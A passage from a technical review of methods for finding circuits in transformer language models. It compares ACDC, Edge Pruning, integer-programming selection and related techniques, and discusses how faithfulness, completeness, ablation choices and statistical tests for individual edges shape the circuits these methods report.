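ACDC, the 2023 algorithm, does this by testing each edge in the graph that earlier deletions have left behind. Working back from the output, Conmy and colleagues take each node v, try deleting the edge from each parent w in turn, and make the deletion permanent if

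D(G ‖ H without w→v) − D(G ‖ H) < τ.

Here G is the full model, H is the graph left so far, D is the average KL divergence between their predictions, and τ is the threshold.

With the redundant pair, deleting the first edge doesn't raise the divergence, so ACDC removes it. The second edge is then the only one carrying the value, and deleting it would raise the divergence, so ACDC keeps it. Unlike removing edges by their individual effects, this preserves the behaviour. But the graph keeps only one of the two edges, and which one depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues test parents in later layers first, so where two parents are interchangeable, the one in the earlier layer survives. They treat the order as a setting of the algorithm and report that it changed the result in one of their experiments. An analyst who wants a small working subgraph may not mind, but one who wants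 a list of real connections will be missing an edge, and the output won't show it.

The threshold also limits the damage from each deletion without limiting the total. If τ is 0.01 and each deletion raises the divergence by 0.009, 77 deletions raise it to 0.69. On the "Mary" and "John" task, that is the divergence from choosing between the two names at random, according to *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's experiments on a version of the task with 30 sentence templates, ACDC's circuits had an even higher divergence when most of the edges were deleted.

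The output measure also affects which heads are recovered. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference between the right and wrong names, they never recovered the heads that work against the right name, because deleting those heads improves the score. KL divergence penalises any departure from the full model's output, so it should keep these heads, but they still appeared only at very small thresholds.

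### Learning all the cuts at once

Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the sequence of tests with an optimisation over every edge together. Their method, Edge Pruning, puts a gate z between 0 and 1 on each edge and leaves the model's weights alone. An edge with clean value y and corrupted value ỹ then delivers

z·y + (1 − z)·ỹ,

so an open gate passes the clean value and a closed gate passes the corrupted one. Training adjusts the gates to keep the predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the share of closed gates towards a target. The weight on the penalty rises while the share is below the target. At the end, a cut-off such as 0.5 turns each gate into a yes or a no.

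This accounts for interactions because the gradient for each gate depends on the current state of the others. In the example with L(u) = u − u²/4, both gates start open and the gradient on each is zero, so training can begin to close one with almost no effect on L. Once one gate has closed, u is 1 and the gradient on the other is 0.5, so closing that one would now affect L.

The final rounding can spoil the result. If both gates settle at 0.4, u is 0.8 and the measure is 0.64, which may look acceptable, but a cut-off of 0.5 then closes both gates and the measure drops to zero. Edge Pruning makes this less likely by adding noise to the gates during training, stretching their range to −0.1 to 1.1, and clipping them to between 0 and 1. The gates are therefore often exactly 0 or 1, and the result is less likely to depend on values in between.

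Bhaskar and colleagues also had to add a gate to each node, which shuts off all the node's outgoing edges at once, because they had trouble deleting enough of the graph during training with edge gates alone.

They compared the methods on the 30-template task in GPT-2 small, with each method deleting about 96.6% of the edges:

| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
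|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | too slow to run | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Edge Pruning's time hardly changes because the number of training steps was fixed. In another comparison on this task, it matched the faithfulness of an ACDC circuit while using 2.65 times fewer edges. This comparison somewhat favours Edge Pruning, which trains on the same divergence that the table reports. However, the test examples were separate from the training examples, and Edge Pruning also did better on task performance. The methods' results were much closer on a simpler version of the task with a single template.

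The method also worked on a much larger model, CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges in this kind of graph. It was tested on evaluating logical expressions such as "not False and True". A circuit of 1,041 edges scored 79.25% when the prompt gave instructions, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt gave worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges. Running the method took 32 high-end processors, partly because it has to store every component's output separately instead of adding them into one stream.

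Because mask learning optimises all the edges together, it can find a subgraph that performs the task in a way the full model doesn't. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the model's computation. Conmy and colleagues found some evidence of this with an older method that learns a mask over components. The method improved its score even on control networks whose trained weights they had reset, where there should have been no circuit to find.

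Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation the search needs. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) first filters edges by their attribution scores, then runs Edge Pruning on those that remain, using the same scores to set the starting values of their gates. This nearly halves the running time.

The first filter has to be loose, because some edges that matter jointly have low individual scores. For example, the four S-inhibition heads in the "Mary" and "John" circuit affect the answer only through other heads, by stopping the name-copying heads from picking the repeated name ("John"). Attribution patching lost some of these four heads when it was used alone to find a small circuit, but the hybrid kept them all. The paper leaves tuning the filter for later work and reports results only for this task in GPT-2 small, so it is unclear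 how loose the filter should be elsewhere.

### Finding the best connected set

The score-based methods of the previous section can also be improved at the final step, where the analyst uses the scores to select the graph's edges. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tried three changes to this step for a competition based on the MIB benchmark. They kept the integrated-gradient scores of Hanna and colleagues.

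The first change uses bootstrapping, or resampling the prompts with replacement, to find edges with unstable scores. Nikankin and colleagues drew ten samples for GPT-2 small on the "Mary" and "John" task and found that 9.1% of the edges with a non-negligible average score changed sign between samples. The researchers compute a confidence interval for each edge's score and keep the edge only if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold on one side of zero.

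That filter is more lenient than it sounds, so 9.1% isn't the share of edges it removes. The spread of scores across bootstrap samples already estimates the uncertainty, but the formula divides that spread by the square root of the number of samples. If an edge's score has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02 across ten samples, the formula gives an interval from 0.008 to 0.032. The edge passes if the threshold is below 0.008, even though about one sample in six would give it a negative score if the scores follow a bell curve. Drawing more bootstrap samples would narrow the interval further without adding new prompts.

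The second change, the positive–negative ratio, reserves part of the graph for edges that help the task. With room for 100 edges and a ratio of 0.6, the method first adds the 60 edges with the highest positive scores, then adds the 40 remaining edges with the largest absolute scores. This prevents a ranking by absolute score from filling the graph with edges that work against the answer.

The third change replaces the greedy search with integer linear programming, a way of finding the best set of yes-or-no choices under constraints. The program chooses at most k edges so that their total score is as high as possible. If an edge is kept, both its nodes must be kept too, and every kept node except the input and output must have at least one kept edge coming in and one going out. Because the graph has no loops, these constraints ensure that every kept edge lies on a complete path from input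 to output.

Suppose a graph has two nodes, A and B, between the input and the output. The edges from A and B to the output score 5 and 4, and the edges from the input to A and B score 0.1 and 3. Only two edges can be kept. A greedy search working back from the output takes the two edges into the output and reaches the limit before it gets to the input. Pruning edges that have no path from the input then deletes both. The integer program selects the path through B, with a total score of 7.

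Nikankin and colleagues chose one combination of changes for each of two measures. They used integer programming with the positive–negative ratio to bring the circuit's behaviour closer to the full model's, and integer programming with bootstrapping to retain more of the task performance. On the test data, each combination beat greedy selection in four of six settings, usually by a small margin, but did worse on the "Mary" and "John" task in Gemma 2 2B.

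The validation results suggest that the best change depends on the goal. Bootstrapping alone improved task performance in all six settings but worsened the match to the full model in four. In Qwen2.5 0.5B on the "Mary" and "John" task, the distance from the full model rose from 0.025 to 0.285. The best positive–negative ratio varied between models and tasks, so it needed tuning for each combination.

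Integer programming scales badly as the number of edges grows, but its main problem seems to be the scores it receives. In early experiments, it found sets with much higher total scores than the greedy search did, but those sets were not much more faithful. The program considers edges together only by requiring them to connect. Its objective still adds up individual scores, with no term for interactions. If two redundant edges each had a score of zero, it would give them no credit for their joint effect.

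### Features that work in combination

FAP-Synergy, a method in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026), measures interactions, but only for features near the cut-off. It selects features of a cross-layer transcoder, a transcoder whose features can write to several later layers instead of one. The method first scores each feature with a version of attribution patching. The highest-scoring features form a core, and the method then reconsiders features near the cut-off.

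For each of these borderline features, the method samples eight partners from the core and measures how much of the original behaviour the pair restores, minus what each feature restores alone. It takes the median over the eight partners, scales it by the partners' own effects, and adds the result to the feature's score only if it is positive. It then uses the revised ranking to choose a fixed number of features, K, for each prompt.

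Chen and colleagues describe a feature in Llama 3.2 1B that this procedure rescued. The feature is active on words that begin with J. It had a positive interaction of 0.156 with a later feature for given names, presumably because the initial letter helps the model recognise a name such as "Jacob". Its interaction with a feature for "Jacob" was −0.375, so the two seem partly redundant. Because the method ignores negative values, it doesn't penalise a feature for duplicating one already in the core, so it can keep both members of a redundant pair where ACDC would keep only one.

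Taking a median limits what the method can detect. If a feature is useless without one particular partner and interacts with no other, its median over eight partners is zero even when the right partner is in the sample. The method instead favours features that help many members of the core a little.

On the "Mary" and "John" task, the revised ranking helped most when the budget was small. These are the KL divergences from the full model, where lower is better:

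| Method | Llama, K = 50 | Llama, K = 200 | Gemma, K = 50 | Gemma, K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution score only | 1.33 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| With synergy | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Ablating one feature at a time | 1.26 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Choosing 75 features by the plain attribution score gave 1.22 on Llama and 0.81 on Gemma, about the same as choosing 50 with synergy. Chen and colleagues conclude that synergy reduces the work of interpreting the features by a third. The reduction may be smaller, because K counts features separately for each prompt, while the work depends on how many different features appear across all the prompts. With 50 features, the circuits recovered only 30% of the logit difference on Llama and 34% on Gemma.

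The bottom row shows that single-feature ablation can rank a long list badly. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any measurable effect when ablated alone, although random choice needed about 4,000 active features to match the top 100 by attribution. Chen and colleagues put the low counts down to redundancy and to other features compensating. The features with a measurable effect included some of the most important ones, which is why ablation was slightly ahead of synergy on Gemma at K = 50. Ablation gave little basis for ranking the rest, so a larger budget barely helped.

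### Learning from circuits that are already known

One could train a model to recognise interactions between edges instead of measuring them on each new task. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* trains a graph neural network, which updates its representation of each item in a graph using information from the item's neighbours. The items here are the edges of a transformer's computation graph, and two edges are neighbours if one leads into the component that the other leaves. The network receives each edge's clean and corrupted values, along with their gradients, and predicts whether the edge belongs to the circuit. Its prediction for one edge can therefore depend on the values and gradients of other edges.

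Training the network requires models whose true circuits are known. To make these, researchers had compiled small programs into transformers, then used those transformers to train more natural-looking ones with the same circuits. The network was trained on 25 combinations of model and task and tested on 16 others. In the median test case, it ranked a random true edge above a random false one about 94.6% of the time, compared with 92.6% when edges exchanged no information.

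The gap was larger for the edges at the top of the ranking. When the selected circuit could be no larger than the true one, median precision was 53.4% with the exchange and 38.1% without it, and recall was 46.2% with it and 30.0% without. So information about neighbouring edges helps, though the test doesn't show that the network uses it to detect interactions. The older methods, ACDC and both attribution methods, still had higher precision and recall at this size, and they don't need known circuits to learn from.

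Those older methods may have been tested on easy cases. The largest test graph had 1,520 edges, and the circuits followed human-written programs, which might contain less redundancy than a language model trained on ordinary text. It is also unclear whether a network trained on such circuits would detect a backup head in GPT-2.

### Retraining the model as edges are removed

All the methods so far leave the model's weights unchanged. Senthil Kumar's Circuit Condensation changes them so that the behaviour fits into fewer edges. Each round ranks the remaining edges with integrated gradients and removes the lowest-scoring 30%. It then trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, until the reduced graph gives outputs close to the original model's. If accuracy on the task drops by more than five percentage points, or the model's perplexity (its average uncertainty about the next token)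 on other text rises by more than 5%, the algorithm restores the previous version and tries removing fewer edges.

Training can turn a redundant pair of edges into a single route. In the example with L(u) = u − u²/4, deleting one edge lowers the measure from 1 to 0.75. Training can bring it back to 1 by making the other edge carry 2 instead of 1. Ablating that remaining edge then lowers the measure by 1, while ablating it in the original model lowered the measure by only 0.25.

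Across the same four behaviours and eight models, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one from integrated gradients on the unmodified model in 30 of 32 cases, and 8.1 times smaller on average. Running the same rounds without retraining gave larger circuits in 29 cases, so most of the reduction comes from the changed weights. An exhaustive check of 19 circuits with at most 13 edges showed that 11 contained no smaller set that met the accuracy requirement.

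The drawback is that the circuit belongs to the retrained model. This model gave the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test examples, and the circuit's edges mostly ranked highly in the original too. But perplexity on a separate set of text rose by a median of 9%, more than the limit applied during training. The condensed circuit for the "Mary" and "John" task in GPT-2 also left out three of the original model's eight backup heads.

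## How is the size of a circuit set by the model's behaviour?

The analyst has to choose a number that sets the circuit's size, such as k, τ or the share of gates to close, whether the method scores edges one at a time or learns all the cuts together. When there are no labels showing whether each edge belongs in the circuit, analysts usually choose the number that gives the smallest circuit that still behaves like the full model.

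### Calculating faithfulness

Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here N is the full model, ∅ is the empty circuit (the model with every component ablated), and m is the output measure, usually the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and a score of 1 means it matches the full model. A score above 1 means m is higher for the circuit than for the full model.

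On the "Mary" and "John" task, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand has a logit difference of 3.10, which is 0.46 lower. If the empty circuit gives the two names equal logits on average, m(∅) is 0 and the hand-found circuit's faithfulness is 3.10/3.56, or 87%.

Faithfulness depends on the baseline. Some researchers ablate with values from a prompt in which the two names have swapped roles. The empty circuit then behaves like the full model on the swapped prompt, so its logit difference is about −3.56, in favour of the wrong name. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.10 would have a faithfulness of (3.10 + 3.56)/(3.56 + 3.56), or 94%. With this baseline, a circuit needs a logit difference of only 2.14, or 60% of the full model's, to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

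### Completeness and minimality

Faithfulness can't detect missing redundant parts. If a model has two identical routes, C₁ and C₂, either of which can produce the answer alone, C₁ is perfectly faithful without C₂. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second criterion, completeness. For every set K of components in the circuit C, the incompleteness score

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where F is the average logit difference, M is the full model and ∖K means "without K". The circuit and the model should, in other words, react similarly to losing the same parts. C₁ fails when K is the whole of C₁, because the circuit then has nothing left while the model still has C₂.

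Their third criterion, minimality, is meant to exclude unnecessary parts. For every component v in the circuit, there must be some set K of other components for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. The set K is there to protect redundant parts. In a circuit that contains both C₁ and C₂, removing part of C₁ changes nothing while C₂ is intact, but it destroys the behaviour once C₂ is gone. How large the change has to be is a separate question, which statistical tests of minimality try to answer.

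Completeness is hard to test because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole groups of heads with the same function, and a greedy search for the worst case. The first two gave small incompleteness scores, but the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference. All 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its value in the full model.

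They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's logit. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's differed by 0.46, so the simpler circuit would be preferred on faithfulness alone. But removing random subsets or whole groups of heads showed that it was much less complete than the larger one.

A check that takes less compute is to ablate the circuit and run the rest of the model, which tests completeness with K equal to the whole circuit. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes this as a test of necessity, whereas ordinary faithfulness tests sufficiency. It reports that the rest of the model scored uniformly low. This check would reveal the missing C₂ but could easily fail to detect backup heads, because they probably depend on the S-inhibition heads for information about which name to avoid, and the check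 ablates those heads with the rest of the circuit.

### Choosing a target

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, needed circuits for many training checkpoints of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They scored edges with integrated gradients, then used a binary search over sizes from one edge to 5% of all edges to look for the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the model's performance. The search tests a size in the middle of the range, then continues in the lower half if that circuit reaches the target and in the upper half if it doesn't. In GPT-2 small, 5% is about 1,600 edges, so the search would need about 11 tests.

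Binary search relies on faithfulness rising with circuit size, but adding an edge that works against the right answer can lower faithfulness. Suppose a circuit of 100 edges scores 82%, one of 800 scores 76% and one of 1,600 scores 85%. A search for the smallest circuit that scores at least 80% might test 800 edges first, fail, and then test only larger circuits, missing the circuit of 100.

The smallest circuit that reaches the target may also be too large to read. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender bias and factual knowledge about gender, uses the same 80% target on models with seven and eight billion parameters. It increases the circuit size in steps of 10,000 edges, each less than 1% of a model's edges.

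Tigges and colleagues say that a high target gives them confidence that their circuits capture most of the mechanisms involved. They acknowledge that a high target doesn't guarantee completeness, and that researchers seldom run Wang and colleagues' test for completeness because it is complex and takes a lot of compute.

The choice of target can matter a lot. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same text, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand small, harmful changes to its token embeddings. Both copies chose the right name on more than 99% of prompts. The table shows how many of the 32,491 edges each copy needed to reach different levels of faithfulness on this task.

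| Target | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarial training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Raising the target from 80% to 95% makes the ordinary model's circuit 16 times as large, so that it includes about half of the model's edges. The target also determines which model seems simpler. At 70% the ordinary model has the smaller circuit, but at 95% its circuit is eight times larger than the other model's. Elimadi tested only a coarse set of sizes, so circuits smaller than those reported could also meet the targets. He considers anything below 85% only part of a circuit, which would rule out the 80% target in the other two studies.

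### Scoring every size at once

Mueller and colleagues didn't want the choice of threshold to affect their comparison of circuit-finding methods, so the MIB benchmark scores each method over a range of sizes. If C_k is the circuit found when the method may keep a share k of the edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, both from k = 0 to k = 1.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and a perfect match, which is a faithfulness of 1, and lower is better. The benchmark estimates both areas from faithfulness at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. It multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the values at its two ends. If faithfulness is 0.8 at 10% of the edges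 and 1.1 at 20%, this interval adds 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 to CPR and 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.015 to CMD.

The two scores reward different circuits. On CPR, a method whose circuits score 1.5 at every size beats one whose circuits score 0.9, but it loses on CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests CPR for finding the parts that make a model perform well, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour. Circuits that are very unlike the model can have a high CPR. Nikankin and colleagues report a CPR of about 5.6 for Gemma 2 2B on the name task, so, averaged over all sizes, the circuits preferred the right name more than five times as strongly as the full model did.

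CMD can penalise a method for finding a real edge. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that a method that correctly gives harmful components large absolute scores will include them early, which lowers its circuits' faithfulness. If a small circuit has a faithfulness of 1, adding a real edge that lowers faithfulness to 0.4 raises the distance from 0 to 0.6, while adding an edge that has no effect leaves the distance at 0.

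Both scores also give little weight to small circuits. Half of the area comes from circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges, and about 2% comes from circuits with less than 2% of the edges. A method whose circuits reproduced none of the behaviour at sizes up to 2% and all of it from 5% upwards would have a CMD of 0.034. That is close to the best methods' CMD of 0.02 to 0.03 on the name task in GPT-2 small, where random selection has a CMD of 0.75. An excellent CMD is therefore weak evidence about circuits with 1–2% of the edges, the size that analysts usually want.

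CPR and CMD help an analyst choose a method, but the analyst still needs a target or a budget of edges to decide how many edges to keep.

### How the ablation changes the score

All these scores also depend on how the analyst removes the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model
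- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement values to use
- whether to ablate at every token or only at certain ones
- whether to remove the clean signal or restore it
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested the hand-made name circuit. Wang and colleagues had got their 87% by ablating nodes at specific tokens, replacing them with averages. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median score rose well above 100%, even though ablating edges matches the circuit's definition more closely. Ablating at every token consistently gave lower scores than ablating at specific tokens, and some combinations of choices gave scores below zero.

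A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 150%)/2, or 112.5%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores for the name circuit. The scores for individual prompts also varied widely, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many single prompts.

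*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured the faithfulness of four circuits for the name task with three kinds of replacement value: an average, a value from a single other prompt, and a constant learned to keep the circuit's output close to the model's.

| Circuit | Average | Single prompt | Learned constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made, 26 heads | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
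| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients, 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The hand-made circuit meets a target of 85% when the replacement values are averages, but not when they come from a single prompt. A search with this target would therefore have stopped at different circuit sizes depending on which replacement it used.

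The choice of ablation can change which edges belong to the true circuit. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only information about the characters' positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, and the edge seems unnecessary. Replacing it with zero removes the information, so the edge becomes essential. Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the true circuit, but the algorithms they tested used values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

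### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

An average score can also hide how the circuit behaves on prompts that the model gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues split the prompts by whether the full model answers them correctly, and measured how often the circuit agrees with the model in each group. When the model is wrong, the circuit has to give the same wrong answer to count as agreeing.

GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran the circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 of the others. With averages as the replacement values, the results were:

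| Circuit | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Ordinary scores miss this because errors are rare. Across all prompts, the hand-made circuit agrees with the model about 98.8% of the time. A rule that always gave the right name would agree 99.1% of the time while reproducing none of the errors. The objective of all three automated methods was to match the model's full output distribution, but it weighted every prompt equally, so errors had little influence on it.

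Circuits may reproduce errors less often than correct answers because errors are close calls, which any small change could reverse. To test this, Zhang and colleagues matched errors with correct answers on which the model had a similar margin between its top two choices. The hand-made circuit still agreed with the model on 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. Close calls explain more of the gap on some other tasks. On difficult science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the model on 80.0% of correct answers before matching and 46.7% after, compared with 54.9% of errors. Even without matching, one circuit for completing Python documentation reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers.

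When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in ACDC's search on the name task, the share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Adding to the hand-made circuit worked better. A search for missing attention heads at particular tokens led to 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, these raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Shifting the circuit's output towards the wrong name, by an amount that lost equally many correct answers, reproduced 20.4%.

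Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence, and this information affects how strongly later heads avoid the repeated name. When Zhang and colleagues gave the added heads the word "snack" instead of the original object, such as "bone", the circuit switched back to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. So the original circuit left out computation that affects the model's answers, even though its faithfulness was 0.96.

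### Why faithfulness doesn't bound precision or recall

A faithful circuit can have any combination of precision and recall. Suppose a model has ten parallel routes to the answer, each with three edges and each sufficient alone, for 30 true edges in total. A circuit with one route and 97 edges that do nothing is perfectly faithful, but its precision is 3% and its recall is 10%. Removing the 97 idle edges raises precision to 100% and leaves recall at 10%. Selecting the smallest faithful circuit works against recall here, because keeping a second route adds three edges without increasing faithfulness.

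The search may not remove the idle edges either. The usual methods add edges in ranked order until the circuit reaches the target, so any false edge that ranks above the last necessary one stays in. A minimality test would remove edges that have no effect in the circuit, but an edge can matter there without mattering in the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues found such edges when they ablated each circuit edge separately in the circuit and in the full model. They suggest the circuits may lack backup components that make up for the loss in the full model.

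Some direct evidence also suggests that faithfulness fails to detect missing edges. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats redundant edges as inputs to an OR gate, edges that have to work together as inputs to an AND gate, and edges whose effects add up as inputs to an ADDER gate. On three tasks, circuits that aimed to include every input to each kind of gate were about as faithful as circuits of the same size from the usual form of ACDC and Edge Pruning, so there was little reason to prefer the more complete circuits based on faithfulness. Faithfulness is also weak evidence that a circuit is specific to its task. *GKnow* found that, on a pronoun-based task, a circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes was more faithful than the circuit found for the pronoun-based task itself.

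Hanna and colleagues note that many circuits can be equally faithful, while a circuit both faithful and complete should be relatively unique. In *MIB*, exact edge patching had the lowest CMD of any method on the name task in GPT-2 small, at 0.02. But on the purpose-built model with a known circuit, it ranked a true edge above a false one only 28% of the time, worse than guessing. The two results come from different models, and Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples, so the comparison is only suggestive.

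### When reproducing the behaviour is the goal

If an analyst only wants a small part of the model that can do the task, a circuit that leaves out nine of ten identical routes is a success. Such a circuit can still be informative about the full model. On four tasks, Bhaskar and colleagues found that every circuit edge that was important to the full model was also important to the circuit, and that an edge's effect in one was almost linearly related to its effect in the other. They tested only edges in the circuit, so their result supports studying those edges but is not evidence about the ones left out.

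Sensitivity to ablation is also less of a problem for this goal, because different ablations can correspond to different questions. Miller and colleagues suggest ablating with zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that determines whether the model outputs a name at all, and with averages if the analyst takes it for granted that the model outputs a name and wants to know how it picks the right one. The analyst has to report the ablation, the prompts and the target along with the circuit, since its size depends on all three.

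The missing errors are harder to dismiss, because mistakes are part of the model's behaviour too. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads are enough to explain how GPT-2 small gets the name right, but explaining why it sometimes picks the wrong name also requires most of Zhang and colleagues' 63 additions, which together more than triple the size of the circuit.

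## Which edges are stronger than chance would produce?

Faithfulness doesn't show which individual edges are real. An analyst can instead compare each edge's score with a null distribution, which is the spread of scores that edges would have if they connected nothing. An edge that scores far above this distribution is a candidate for a real connection. The cut-off depends on how many false edges the analyst will tolerate. Defining "connected nothing" for a trained network is hard because different definitions give very different graphs.

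### Correcting for many tests

An edge's p-value is the probability that a score drawn from the null distribution is at least as high as the edge's score. If 1% of chance scores are 0.3 or higher, an edge that scores 0.3 has a p-value of 0.01. The p-value isn't the probability that the edge is false, which also depends on how many edges in the graph are real.

In a large graph, many edges will have low p-values by chance. One kind of weight graph for GPT-2 small has 28,512 candidate edges between attention heads. If none were real, about 1,426 would still have p-values below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.0000018. The probability of keeping even one false edge is then at most 5%, but many real edges will also miss the cut-off.

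An analyst who can accept some false edges can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false edges among those selected. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (1995) estimates this share at each possible p-value cut-off p. If all m edges were false, about m × p of them would have p-values of p or less. If k edges actually do, the estimated false share is m × p / k. The procedure keeps the k edges with the smallest p-values, using the largest k for which the estimate is no higher than the target.

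With six edges and a target of 5%, the calculation looks like this:

| Rank k | p-value | Estimated false share, 6p/k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.012 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 0.028 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 0.032 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.045 | 5.4% |
| 6 | 0.600 | 60.0% |

The largest k that meets the target is 4, so the procedure keeps the first four edges. It keeps the third even though the estimate at k = 3 is 5.6%. Bonferroni would keep only the first edge, and an uncorrected cut-off of 0.05 would keep five.

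If the null distribution is right, a false discovery rate of 5% means an expected precision of about 95%, but it doesn't determine recall.

### Rotating the heads at random

Wang applies this approach to the communication map, the weight graph scored by the coupling coefficient C, which measures how well two components' directions line up. An earlier head can affect a later head's queries, keys or values, so each pair of heads gets three scores. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, which gives the 28,512 candidate edges mentioned above.

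To get a null distribution, Wang imagines rotating one head's directions at random while keeping their relative strengths. The average of C² under these rotations is exactly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. The squared cosines between any direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so a random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/d with each axis. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a typical chance value of C is about 0.036.

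How much C² varies around 1/d depends on the pair. A component that writes equally in every direction is unchanged by rotation, so its C² never varies, while a component that writes in only one direction gives widely varying values. Wang derives the variance for each pair and calculates

z = (C² − 1/d) / (standard deviation of C² under rotation).

This is how many of GPT-2 small's head pairs were at least two standard deviations from chance:

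| What the earlier head affects | Above chance | Below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 55% | 34% |
| Queries | 61% | 27% |
| Values | 25% | 65% |

On average, 47% of pairs were significantly above chance and 42% were significantly below it. In a randomly initialised GPT-2, about 2% fell on each side, as expected. The null distribution is therefore accurate for an untrained model, but few pairs in the trained model fit it. Keeping every edge with z of at least 2 would give a graph of about 13,400 edges. A significant score against this null shows that training has aligned the two heads, which is too common to be much use for selecting edges.

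### Comparing pairs with similar pairs

For the selection itself, Wang uses an empirical null distribution, which is estimated from the trained model's own scores. The candidates are divided into strata, groups that share a channel (keys, queries or values) and a number of layers between the two heads. GPT-2 small has 33 of these. Within each stratum, the score is

z = (C − median) / (1.4826 × MAD),

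where the MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance from the median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the scores follow a bell curve. If a stratum has a median of 0.05 and a MAD of 0.01, an edge with C = 0.10 has a z of 3.4 and a p-value of about 0.0004.

The median and MAD are useful because a few very strong edges barely affect them. When Wang used the mean and standard deviation instead, strong edges inflated the estimated spread by up to five times, and 61% of the selected edges were no longer selected.

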